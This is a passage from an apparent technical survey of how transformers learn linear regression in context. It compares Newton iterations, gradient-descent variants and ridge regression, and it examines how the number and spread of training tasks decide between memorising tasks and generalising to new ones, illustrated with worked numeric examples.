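B_{k+1} = 2B_k − B_k XᵀX B_k,
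w_k = B_k Xᵀy.

The same rule works for ordinary numbers. To find 1/s without dividing, start with a guess b and replace it with 2b − sb². If b is 0.9/s, the next value is 0.99/s and the one after that 0.9999/s. The relative error goes from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001, so each step squares it. For matrices, the corresponding identity is

I − B_{k+1}XᵀX = (I − B_k XᵀX)².

The method converges if α is positive and less than 2 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue. (Fu and colleagues give α as equal to this limit, but at that value the error in the direction of the largest eigenvalue would never shrink.) In the running example, the limit is 0.29. With α = 0.2, the initial error in the slow direction is 1 − 0.2 · 0.382² = 0.971. The table compares this error with that of gradient descent from zero, with η/n = 0.6.

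| Steps | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.971 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.888 |
| 4 | 0.353 | 0.623 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.0005 |

Newton's method is behind for the first five steps, because squaring a number close to 1 hardly changes it. After eight steps it predicts −0.999 for the query, while gradient descent predicts −0.81. Gradient descent needs about 29 steps to reach the same error in the slow direction, and 58 to match a ninth Newton step. In general, to reach an error of ε, gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps, where κ is the condition number, while Newton's method needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε).

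Fu and colleagues trained the same 12-layer model as Garg and colleagues on the same kind of prompts. They froze the model and trained a new output map for each layer, to see how accurate a prediction that layer's activations already allowed. The predictions improved with depth. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps at which each algorithm's errors were most similar to that layer's.

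Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers essentially gave the least-squares prediction. The weight vectors implied by the predictions showed the same pattern. This evidence is behavioural, although it uses the inner layers as well as the final output.

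A harder test used inputs whose covariance had a condition number of 100, with half the eigenvalues equal to 100 and half equal to 1. The eigenvectors were drawn at random for each prompt, so no fixed preconditioner would suit every prompt. A transformer trained on these prompts performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, as with ordinary inputs, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to do as well.

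Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with limited memory. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. It behaved more like a method that takes one gradient step for each new example. They suggest that a transformer can run a more complex algorithm because attention gives it access to all the examples at once.

They support their account with a construction in which a transformer performs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Three layers set up the first estimate, each iteration takes one layer, and five more layers produce the prediction. The length of the construction's token vectors grows only in proportion to d. This fits their experiments, in which models with vectors of length 32 or 64 could match least squares in 20 dimensions and narrower ones could not.

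However, the trained model cannot be using this particular construction. The construction would complete only four iterations in the model's 12 layers, but the model's accuracy corresponds to about 21. The construction also replaces softmax with a simpler function and lets tokens attend to later ones, which the trained model does not allow.

### Why equal speed does not identify the algorithm

Fu and colleagues conclude that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They do not claim that it runs Newton's method itself. They found the same linear relation between layers and steps for BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from successive gradients. Conjugate gradient and a memory-saving version of BFGS, which have less complete curvature information, converged more slowly than the transformer.

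In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved that GD++ with suitable parameters also needs only on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) steps. It is this fast because its rule for eigenvalues, s(1 − γs)², contains an s³ term, so applying the rule repeatedly produces s⁹, then s²⁷. The highest power also grows exponentially in Newton's iterations, but in plain gradient descent it rises by only one per step, because each step multiplies by XᵀX once.

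So the curvature-corrected gradient steps of von Oswald and colleagues and the Newton iterations of Fu and colleagues predict the same rate of convergence, and we cannot tell which a model computes from a linear relation between layers and iterations. Suppose one method squares its error at every step and another cubes it. Two cubing steps raise the error to the ninth power, which takes about 3.2 squaring steps, and four cubing steps match about 6.3. The step counts are proportional even though the methods are different. Likewise, a layer that matches three Newton iterations raises the error to roughly the eighth power, but it could do so by a different computation.

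The two accounts differ in their intermediate quantities. A model running Newton's method has to represent the estimated inverse B_k, or its product with the inputs, while a model running GD++ replaces the inputs with rescaled ones. Probing for these quantities would distinguish the two accounts better than probing for Xᵀy. Researchers could then alter one of these quantities at one layer and check whether later layers change as they would under the algorithm. Even these tests might be ambiguous, because both methods multiply the inputs by polynomials in XᵀX.

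### Adapting to unknown noise

If all training prompts have the same noise level, training can build the right ridge penalty into the network's parameters. Vladymyrov and colleagues instead drew a new noise level σ for each prompt. The best penalty then varies too, and the network has to infer it from the examples in the prompt.

They trained linear attention models with one to seven layers on prompts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions. One version had unrestricted matrices. Another had diagonal matrices, which leave only four numbers per layer to control how inputs and outputs affect each other, and the third, GD++, used two of those four. They compared all three with two forms of ridge regression. The first estimated the noise in each prompt from the errors left by least squares, and the second did the same but had two extra parameters tuned for the problem.

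When σ varied uniformly between 0 and a maximum of at least 4, the four-layer models with unrestricted or diagonal matrices beat the first of these ridge methods. With five or more layers, they also matched or beat the tuned version. An iterative version of the first ridge method, which used gradient descent instead of a matrix inverse, needed about 100 iterations. GD++ did much worse and behaved like ridge regression with one fixed penalty for all prompts.

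The two numbers missing from GD++ suggest how the other models adapt. One rescales the outputs:

y_i ← (1 + c Σ_j y_j²) y_i,

with a negative c. Noise makes the sum of squares larger, so noisy prompts shrink more, and the prediction stored in the query token shrinks by the same factor. This imitates ridge regression, which for evenly spread inputs is roughly n/(n + σ²) times the least-squares solution. With 20 examples, that factor is 0.95 for σ = 1 and 0.44 for σ = 5.

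The other number lets the outputs alter the inputs, which multiplies the size of the next gradient step by approximately 1 + c′ Σ r_i², where r_i is the error that least squares leaves on example i. If c′ is negative, the step is smaller for noisier prompts. Stopping a fit early has a similar effect, because the weights fit less of the noise.

The researchers proved by construction that two layers can reach the optimal ridge solution in the special case of two possible noise levels and unlimited examples. In the experiments, the GD++ model, which was trained without the extra terms, did not adapt, which adds behavioural evidence that those terms matter. The trained weights were also close to diagonal, as the analysis assumes. It is less clear how far a seven-layer model relies on either mechanism, because the terms interact across layers.

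When the noise level σ was always 1 or 3 during training, the model with unrestricted matrices had a lower error than the diagonal one at those levels, but a higher error at levels it hadn't been trained on.

### Choosing between algorithms

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose that a transformer can contain several algorithms and choose one for each prompt. They construct networks that perform ridge regression, the Lasso, logistic regression (a standard method for yes-or-no outputs) and gradient descent on a small neural network. The main component is a network with L + 1 layers that approximates L gradient steps on many kinds of loss, with an error that grows only in proportion to L.

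They then added two ways for the network to choose a method. In the first, the network divides the examples into a training part and a validation part. It runs ridge regression with several penalties on the training part and keeps the version that predicts the validation part best. In the second, the network first checks a simple property of the prompt. For instance, it uses logistic regression if all the outputs are 0 or 1, and otherwise it uses linear regression.

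Bai and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts with a noise level of either 0.1 or 0.5, without marking which level each prompt had. Given 20 examples, it came close to the lowest possible error at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Transformers trained at only one level were nearly optimal at that level and worse at the other.

This shows that the model adapts, but not that it selects an algorithm by validation. The Bayes-optimal predictor for such a mixture averages the two ridge predictions, weighting each by the probability of its noise level given the examples. After enough examples, one weight is close to 1, and averaging is hard to distinguish from selecting one prediction. A network could also adapt by adjusting its step size, as in the analysis by Vladymyrov and colleagues, without computing two separate ridge solutions.

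### Division by layer normalisation

Gradient descent and iterative Newton both avoid division by repeating multiplications. Hagiwara showed in 2026 that a small transformer can instead divide directly and so compute the closed-form least-squares solution. The tasks have one input x and an intercept, and the prediction at a query u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the outputs. The running example has this form, since the first coordinate of both inputs is 1 and so acts as an intercept. The second coordinates are 0 and 1, and the outputs are 2 and 1. This gives V = 0.25, C = −0.25 and a slope of −1, which is the second coefficient of w.

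The division uses layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides the vector by its standard deviation. Akyürek and colleagues had already used it for the division in their constructions. Suppose that an attention layer produces the vector

(V, εC, −εC, −V)

with a very small ε. The mean is 0, and the standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2, because the middle entries are negligible. After normalisation the second entry is √2 · ε · C/V. Multiplying it by a constant gives the slope C/V. In Hagiwara's network, a first layer subtracts the averages and a second one computes the variance and covariance and divides. It needs only four numbers per token.

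The first version of the construction is accurate only for long prompts, because its averages include the query. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) removed this limitation with a mask that excludes the query from the averages.

For each version, Hagiwara trained ten networks of the same size to reproduce the least-squares prediction on prompts with 50 examples, with a penalty on some of the weights to encourage simple solutions. If a network divides by V as in the construction, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalisation should correlate with 1/V across prompts. With the mask, this correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten networks.

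One of these two had the lowest error of all, 0.000058. A regression on possible intermediate terms reproduced its output almost perfectly, with coefficients close to those of the least-squares formula. Unlike in the construction, however, different parts of the network's last layer contributed extra terms, which cancelled in the total.

Gradient descent could produce the same accuracy, since four steps with a well-chosen step size gave an error of 0.000061. Hagiwara thinks the trained network probably doesn't work this way, because two layers may be too few to carry out enough steps. In a larger network, gradient descent might be the easier solution to find.

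In one trained network without the mask, Hagiwara set all but one of the 204 weights that form the final output to zero. The predictions still lay close to the least-squares line, so a single number in the query token contained most of the answer. This shows where the result is, but does not test the division that is supposed to produce it. The most accurate of the ten networks without the mask had a correlation of only 0.51, so it probably used a different method.

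## How the training tasks decide between memorising and learning

Akyürek, von Oswald, Fu and their colleagues drew a new weight vector w for every training prompt, so their transformers had no fixed list of tasks to memorise. If pretraining contains only M distinct weight vectors, a model can lower its training loss either by storing the M vectors and working out which one a prompt uses, or by learning to estimate any w from the examples. Only the second method works on a task that was not in pretraining. Garg and colleagues had already seen a model learn the second method with only 10,000 weight vectors, and later researchers varied the training tasks more systematically to find out when a model memorises and when it learns from the prompt.

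### Pretraining as a prior

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. (This is a different group from the one that studied the starting point of the gradient step.) On their account, pretraining gives the model a prior, which is a probability for each task before any examples, and the examples in the prompt update these probabilities. The prediction is then an average over tasks t:

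p(y | x, examples) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) · p(t | examples).

Suppose translating into English and forming the French plural are equally probable at first. If translation gives "house" as the output for "maison" with probability 0.5, and the plural rule gives it with probability 0.001, the single pair maison → house raises the probability of translation from 0.5 to 0.998. A few examples are enough because the model only has to choose between rules it already has. The account therefore fits the evidence that language models often recognise a task rather than learn it.

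The Bayesian account of in-context learning also has support in small models. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on several families of linear and nonlinear functions. Where they could calculate the Bayesian prediction, large enough transformers came close to it. But the transformers could also learn kinds of functions that were not in pretraining, and when they did, they departed from the Bayesian predictor.

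### Two predictors for a finite set of tasks

Regression makes the Bayesian account exact. Let pretraining contain the weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾, all equally common, and let the outputs have normal noise with variance σ². For each stored vector, add up its squared errors on the context examples:

S_m = Σ_i (y_i − w⁽ᵐ⁾·x_i)².

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prompt uses w⁽ᵐ⁾ is

p_m = exp(−S_m/2σ²) / Σ_k exp(−S_k/2σ²),

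because the prior probability 1/M is the same for every task and cancels. The best prediction uses the average weight vector

ŵ = Σ_m p_m w⁽ᵐ⁾.

No method has a lower average error on prompts from this set of tasks than the memorising predictor. Raventós, Paul and colleagues call it the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023).

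The other candidate is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², which is Bayes-optimal when w is drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ² per coordinate. Both methods apply Bayes' rule to the same examples and differ only in the prior.

A case with M = 2 shows how much the prior matters. Suppose that pretraining contained only the vectors (2, −1) and (1, 0), that σ² = 0.25, and that ridge regression assumes τ² = 1. The prompt has the running example's inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the query (0, 1).

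If the outputs are 2 and 1, the first vector fits perfectly and the second has a squared error of 1. Their unnormalised weights are 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Their weighted average is (1.88, −0.88), and the memorising predictor gives −0.88 for the query, close to the true answer of −1. Ridge regression gives (1.52, −0.41) and predicts −0.41, which is much less accurate.

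If the prompt instead comes from a new task, w = (2, 1), the outputs are 2 and 3 and the true answer is 1. The stored vectors have squared errors of 4 and 5. Neither vector fits, but their errors differ by the same amount as before, so the probabilities are still 0.88 and 0.12 and the prediction is still −0.88. Ridge regression predicts 0.97.

| Prompt | True answer | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
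|---|---|---|---|
| Stored task, two examples | −1 | −0.88 | −0.41 |
| Stored task, each example ten times | −1 | −1.00 | −0.91 |
| New task, two examples | 1 | −0.88 | 0.97 |
| New task, each example ten times | 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

When none of its stored tasks is right, more examples make the memorising predictor put more weight on a wrong one. It can only return averages of its stored vectors, so it cannot use the evidence that they are all wrong.

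### How many tasks a transformer needs

Raventós and colleagues tested which of the two predictors a trained transformer resembles. Their tasks had 8 dimensions, a noise variance of 0.25 and up to 16 input-output pairs per prompt. Before training, they fixed a set of M weight vectors, then drew each prompt's w from that set, with fresh inputs and noise. The main model had 8 layers, shared GPT-2's general design and was trained on 128 million prompts.

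With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor, performing nearly optimally on those tasks but poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its error on new ones fell towards that of ridge regression, much faster than the memorising predictor's error did. On weight vectors halfway between two training tasks, a model trained on 32 tasks did as badly as the memorising predictor. A model trained on 1,024 tasks did better but fell short of ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 tasks matched it.

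This change was gradual. To look for a sharper boundary, the researchers kept the number of tasks, M, fixed and doubled or quadrupled the number of training prompts. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra prompts made the model less like ridge regression. Above the threshold they made it more like ridge regression, even on the training tasks, although more prompts per task would be expected to make memorising easier. The researchers infer that with unlimited prompts per task the transition would be abrupt.

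The threshold was roughly proportional to the dimension d, at about 2¹⁴ tasks for d = 8, 2¹⁵ for d = 16 and 2¹⁶ for d = 32. The number of tasks the memorising predictor needs rises exponentially with d, because it needs a stored vector near every possible w. With about a million tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at all three values of d, while the memorising predictor moved further from it as d grew.

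The threshold also depends on the model. A smaller transformer with 4 layers had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making that model wider or deeper raised the threshold, so larger models needed more distinct training tasks before they stopped memorising them. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

### In what sense the result is non-Bayesian

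Raventós and colleagues call in-context learning above the threshold non-Bayesian because the model departs from the Bayes-optimal predictor for its M training tasks. Training rewards only accuracy on those tasks, and the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on them. The transformer ended with a higher loss, which allowed it to solve new tasks.

The term refers to the training distribution, not to Bayes' rule, since ridge regression is itself a Bayesian method. The model behaves as if its prior were the whole normal distribution from which the researchers drew the M vectors. When they instead drew the vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, models above the threshold approached the best predictor for that distribution. So the training tasks shaped the model's prior, but the prior was smoother than the list of tasks. The result rules out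 only the claim that the model predicts by weighting the individual tasks from its pretraining.

The transformer did better than a memorising predictor whose stored vectors were blurred. The researchers made this comparison to test whether the transformer might itself be memorising imprecisely. They replaced each stored vector with a normal distribution centred on it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks.

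A shortage of parameters does not obviously explain the threshold either. The 32,768 weight vectors have about 260,000 coefficients in total, while 8 layers of this width have about 1.6 million parameters. However, a memorising network also has to compare the stored vectors with the prompt, and nobody has worked out how many parameters that would take.

### The theory for one attention layer

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for the error of a single linear attention layer trained on a finite set of tasks. The formulas apply as the dimension d goes to infinity, with the number of examples per prompt and the number of tasks growing in proportion to d, and the number of training prompts in proportion to d². The examples must grow with d because a weight vector has d unknown coefficients, and the tasks must grow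 with d to show how weight vectors vary in all directions. The number of training prompts grows with d² because the layer has about d² parameters to fit.

They measured generalisation as the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. The gap is zero for ridge regression, which treats all tasks alike. For the linear layer without noise, when prompts are long and training prompts plentiful, the gap is

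1 − M/d if M < d, and 0 if M > d,

on a scale where always predicting 0 has an error of 1. Noise makes the gap larger below M = d but leaves the transition where it is.

In this limit, the transition occurs at M = d because the layer needs d training tasks to learn to handle every w. In a long prompt with standard normal inputs, the average of the products y_i x_i is almost exactly w. The layer multiplies this average by a matrix A, so training only requires A to leave each training vector unchanged. If the only training task is (2, −1), the layer learns to keep only the part of any vector that lies along (2, −1). It turns the new task (2, 1) into (1.2, −0.6) and predicts −0.6 for the query (0, 1), where the true answer is 1. Adding a second training task, (1, 0), forces A to be the identity matrix, and the layer then handles every w correctly. With M training tasks in d dimensions, the layer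 keeps on average M/d of a new vector's squared length.

On the same two tasks, the memorising predictor reached the wrong answer with near-certainty. The linear layer avoids this mistake because it cannot represent the exponential weights p_m. Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that linear attention cannot express the memorising solution, so theories based on linear attention cannot describe how a model moves towards that solution.

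This limitation matters when comparing Lu and colleagues with Raventós and colleagues, whose threshold at d = 8 corresponds to M/d between 2,048 and 4,096. Both thresholds grow in proportion to d, but they differ by a factor of thousands. Lu and colleagues also trained a transformer with two blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers, and its gap approached zero with fewer than d tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that Lu and colleagues trained their transformer on 10d² prompts (4,000 for d = 20), repeated many times, whereas Raventós and colleagues used 128 million. A model trained on so few prompts may learn the average structure of the tasks without learning enough about each one to memorise it.

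The theory also predicts that error on new prompts rises sharply when the number of training prompts is close to the number of parameters, about d², because the layer can then only just fit them all, noise included. The error falls again with more prompts. Transformers with softmax attention had a similar peak, at a number of prompts that grew roughly as d². *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* shows that with half as many prompts as parameters, the loss is flat along half the directions in parameter space, so the data cannot determine the layer's behaviour along those directions. Lu and colleagues doubt that the peak carries over to language models, which train on most of their text only once. Parts of their derivation are not rigorous, though simulations match the formulas closely.

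Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, proved a bound for the same kind of layer without assuming infinite dimensions. They found that effective pretraining requires only a small number of tasks. Their guarantee covers new tasks from the same normal distribution, with a fixed number of examples per prompt. Like the result of Lu and colleagues, it concerns a layer that has little ability to memorise.

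### Test tasks from a different distribution

A new task can also come from a different distribution than the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case, where the training weight vectors have covariance matrix C_train and the test weight vectors have C_test. The error of the linear layer is the sum of two terms, and only the second depends on how well the directions of the two matrices match.

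A simplified version of the second term is trace(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d. Suppose d = 2 and the training vectors have variance 1.5 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. If the test vectors have the same variances, the measure is 1. If their total variance is still 2 but is all in the first coordinate, the measure falls to 0.67, and if it is all in the second, the measure rises to 2. Test tasks are harder when they depend on coefficients that hardly varied in training.

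The full measure replaces C_train⁻¹ with a matrix that also accounts for the number of tasks, the noise and the prompt length. The researchers used it to predict the errors of a two-layer softmax transformer in 20 dimensions on various test distributions. It ranked the distributions by difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple version. So the measure works for a small real transformer as well as for the linear layer, at least for comparing test distributions.

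Counterintuitively, adding training tasks from C_train can raise the error on badly matched test tasks, because the layer specialises further in the directions that vary most in training. Training on the test distribution is not always best either. Letey and colleagues calculate that when there are few training tasks, the layer can do better if they are concentrated in fewer directions than the test tasks, because it then learns the most important directions well instead of all of them poorly. This advantage weakens as M grows.

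### How widely the tasks are spread

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how spread out the tasks were and did not limit their number. Each weight vector had 10 dimensions and length 1, so it was a point on a sphere. The training vectors came only from a cap of the sphere, which contained every point within an angle φ of one pole. At φ = 180°, the cap is the whole sphere. They trained 10-layer transformers on prompts with 50 examples, then tested them on vectors from the whole sphere.

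Without noise, models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or larger, the error was low everywhere, even at the opposite pole. With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°.

The missing region is smaller than these angles suggest. In 10 dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the surface and one of 135° covers over 99%. Still, the vectors at the opposite pole are 60° or 45° away from any training task, respectively, and a Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap gives them zero probability. The transformers beat that predictor there. They also showed some ability outside the training region starting at φ = 45°, when the cap covers less than 1% of the surface.

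Specialising helped when prompts were short. Models trained on small caps were then more accurate than least squares inside the cap, because they could rely on what they had learned about w during training. Models trained on large caps performed much like least squares.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both the size of the cap and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048) across 480 models. With few tasks, a model learned only those tasks. With many tasks from a small cap, it could learn new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. It generalised to the whole sphere only when there were many tasks and they were widely spread. The number of tasks alone therefore does not predict whether a model will handle a new one.

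### Generalising first and memorising later

Which of the two solutions the transformer learns also depends on how long it trains. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for up to 2 million steps. When M was well below the threshold, the model's predictions moved towards ridge regression until a turning point, then towards the memorising predictor. The number of steps before the turning point grew roughly as M^0.47, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by about 40%. With more than 1,024 tasks, no turning point appeared before training ended.

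Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can emerge during training and later disappear, an effect they called transience. Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied transience in transformers trained on linear regression. These models can perform better on new tasks if training stops early, even though the training loss is still falling.

Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict the choice of solution from a trade-off between fit and complexity. They describe the model's behaviour as a weighted mixture of the memorising and generalising predictors, with weights that shift during training. A simplified version of the trade-off is that memorising wins once

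N · G > C,

where N is the number of training prompts, G is how much memorising lowers the average loss per prompt, and C is the extra complexity of a solution that stores M weight vectors. Early in training N is small, and the simpler solution wins. Doubling M roughly doubles C. It also reduces G, since a larger set of tasks leaves less to gain from knowing exactly which vectors it contains. The N at which memorising takes over must then more than double, and for large enough M it exceeds the length of any practical training run.

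Raventós and colleagues argue that their threshold in M is not simply the point at which a training run ends too early for memorising to win, as this account would allow. If the turning point had continued to follow the same power of M, the longer runs should have revealed it for somewhat larger M, but in those models the distance to ridge regression kept falling. Models above the threshold also closely resembled one trained on unlimited tasks. Training loss did not rise along a straight line through parameter space between them and that model, whereas large loss barriers separated it from models trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks.

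### Separate circuits for memorising and generalising

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both kinds of threshold in one model. Their prompts came from Markov chains rather than regression problems. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each task was a table of these probabilities for 10 symbols. They trained a two-layer transformer on a fixed set of K tables. It could memorise them, or it could estimate the table of a new chain by counting which symbols follow which in the prompt.

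The researchers traced the two solutions by replacing the value of one connection at a time with its average and measuring how the output changed. The generalising circuit is an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what followed them. The memorising circuit turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector and averages these vectors over the prompt. Its last feed-forward network then converts the average into the probabilities of the chain it has identified. When the researchers inserted the average from a prompt of chain B into a prompt of chain A, the model predicted according to chain B, which shows that it uses the average to identify the task.

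The model's behaviour changed at two values of K.

- Below about 94 chains, it memorised them without ever forming the induction head.
- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the induction head formed first and the model generalised, but with enough training it switched to memorising. The generalising period grew longer as K approached 7,000.
- Above about 7,000 chains, generalisation appears to be permanent. This boundary is an extrapolation, because no training run can show that a model will never memorise.

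The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorising, by telling the network which chain each prompt came from, raised it about tenfold. Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper threshold to capacity. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, the limit depended mostly on the length of the averaged vector and the depth of the network that decodes it.

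This picture could reconcile the results on regression. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found resembles the upper one, since above it more training did not bring memorising back, and smaller models had lower thresholds. The comparison is tentative because nobody has traced the two circuits in a regression transformer in this way. The circuits' roles can also overlap, since Gibson and colleagues found that, with a long enough averaged vector and enough different chains, the averaging circuit could generalise to new chains without an induction head.

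### In-context learning without attention or learned features

Turnbull and Simon showed that a much simpler method first generalises and then memorises on the same regression task. Their method is kernel regression, which compares a new prompt with every training prompt by a fixed similarity function and combines the training answers accordingly. If z is the whole prompt written as one long list of numbers, the prediction is

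f(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ y,

where k(z) contains the similarities between z and the training prompts, K contains those among the training prompts, y lists the training answers and δ is a small penalty. (The single softmax layer that He and colleagues analysed also performs a type of kernel regression, but it compares the inputs within one prompt.) The method has no attention and no layers. It also has no feature learning, which means that training does not change how it represents a prompt.

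A kernel method of this sort learns simple functions of z first and more complicated ones as the number of training prompts grows. Turnbull and Simon worked out the order in which it learns these functions for linear regression.

1. The method first predicts with the average of the training weight vectors and ignores the examples.
2. It then learns a function of degree three, made of products of an output y_i, a coordinate of x_i and a coordinate of the query. If the training vectors average to zero, this function uses the weight vector Σ_i y_i x_i / (n + d + 1) for standard normal inputs.
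3. Functions of higher degree follow, which depend on finer statistics of the training tasks and pull the prediction towards the stored vectors.

The weight vector in the second stage is the same one that the best single layer of linear attention computes on noise-free tasks, by taking a gradient step of optimal size. This step works for any w. The kernel method arrives at it as a first approximation to the memorising predictor, the function that the training data define. Turnbull and Simon therefore describe generalisation as underfitting, meaning that the method solves new tasks only because it has not yet learned the details of the training tasks.

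The finer statistics in the third stage include skewness, which measures asymmetry, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. A normal distribution has no structure beyond its mean and covariance, but a finite sample from it does by chance, and a smaller sample has more of this structure to memorise. This explains the effect of M without reference to circuits. In experiments with a network whose features stayed fixed, the error on new tasks fell after 100,000 to a million training prompts, as the degree-three function developed, and rose again after about 10 million.

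If the theory is right, the number of tasks matters less than their arrangement. Turnbull and Simon tested this in 3 dimensions with only 4 tasks, which they chose to have an average of zero and equal variance in every direction. With 96 examples per prompt, the fixed-feature network solved new tasks almost perfectly, and it had not begun to memorise the 4 tasks after a billion prompts.

They also tested 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, on 256 tasks in 8 dimensions with the noise level that Raventós and colleagues used. All the task sets had the same mean and covariance. Transformers trained on an ordinary random set first approached ridge regression and then memorised. Reducing the set's excess kurtosis to 30% delayed memorising, and removing it entirely kept the transformer generalising until training ended. Since 256 tasks is far below the threshold of 2¹⁴, this is strong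 evidence that a threshold in M holds only for tasks drawn at random from a particular distribution.

### What is left for explanations specific to transformers

The kernel result shows that attention, induction heads and competing circuits are not necessary for a model to solve new regression tasks, for the number of training tasks to matter, or for generalisation to fade with more training. Turnbull and Simon also cite Tong and Pehlevan (2025), who found that plain feed-forward networks learn linear regression in context much as transformers do. A transformer's ability to solve new regression problems is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a mechanism unique to transformers.

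The mechanisms can still determine what a particular transformer does. Gibson and colleagues moved the threshold by changing the speed of one circuit, which would not have worked if the circuits were irrelevant. A kernel method has no capacity limit of the kind they propose, so it should eventually memorise any finite set of tasks. It therefore does not explain why some transformers appear to stay with the generalising solution permanently. Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and they leave open what happens with natural language.

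The two also differ in accuracy. On average, the degree-three function recovers only n/(n + d + 1) of w. With 15 examples in 8 dimensions, that is 63%, and adding a degree-five term can raise it to 84% in favourable cases. Transformers above the threshold match ridge regression on such prompts, so they must correct for correlations among each prompt's inputs. Explanations based on depth and attention are still needed to show how they make this correction and how they learn it from a practical number of training prompts.

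## Where trained models fail and standard regression does not

Least squares works on any inputs, so a transformer that runs it should also be accurate on prompts unlike those in its training. Garg and colleagues' model was accurate on some such prompts but failed when they rescaled the inputs. Later studies have found more such failures, and some conclude that transformers do not learn standard regression algorithms.

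The statement that a transformer "runs least squares" can mean three different things:

- **Same outputs.** On prompts like those in training, the model's predictions match those of least squares.
- **Same procedure.** The model reaches its predictions by the steps of a known algorithm for least squares.
- **Same generality.** The model is accurate wherever least squares is.

If a trained model fails on unusual prompts where standard regression succeeds, the claim that they are equally general is false, but the other two claims may still hold. A pocket calculator shows an error when a product is too long for its display, yet it multiplies smaller numbers by the usual method. A failure is evidence against the claim that the model uses the same procedure only if it differs from what that procedure would produce with limited precision or with part of its input missing.

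### Directions missing from training

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on noise-free tasks with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples. They projected every training input onto the same random 10-dimensional subspace but let the weight vectors vary in all 20 dimensions. They then tested the model on inputs from the training subspace, from the 10-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it, and from the whole space.

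On inputs from the training subspace, the model did about as well as least squares until there were enough examples to determine the answer, after which the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude lower. The model did much worse on inputs from the orthogonal subspace, although least squares does equally well on both. When the researchers blended the two kinds of input, the model's error rose gradually with the share from the orthogonal subspace.

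A small case shows how a model can fit its training data perfectly and still fail in this way. Suppose that the second coordinate of every training input is 0. The rule

ŵ₁ = Σ_i x_i1 y_i / Σ_i x_i1², ŵ₂ = 0,

where x_i1 is the first coordinate of input i, then gives the same predictions as least squares on every training prompt. In the running example, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and outputs 2 and 1, it gives ŵ₁ = 1.5. The prediction for the query (0, 1) is 0 instead of −1. The estimate of the first coefficient is also wrong, 1.5 instead of 2, because the rule attributes the effect of the second coordinate to the first.

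If the transformer had learned such a rule, it would behave like least squares applied to inputs projected onto the training subspace. Hill and colleagues ran that method on the blended inputs, and its errors differed from the transformer's, so the transformer does not simply run least squares on the familiar part of each input.

### Is the failure only what training asked for?

One explanation is that training does not require a model to handle directions it has never seen. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) formalise this in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, proving that the predictor with the lowest training loss is Bayes-optimal on the prompts that training can produce. On all other prompts, the loss does not constrain the predictor, so its behaviour depends on the architecture and the optimiser.

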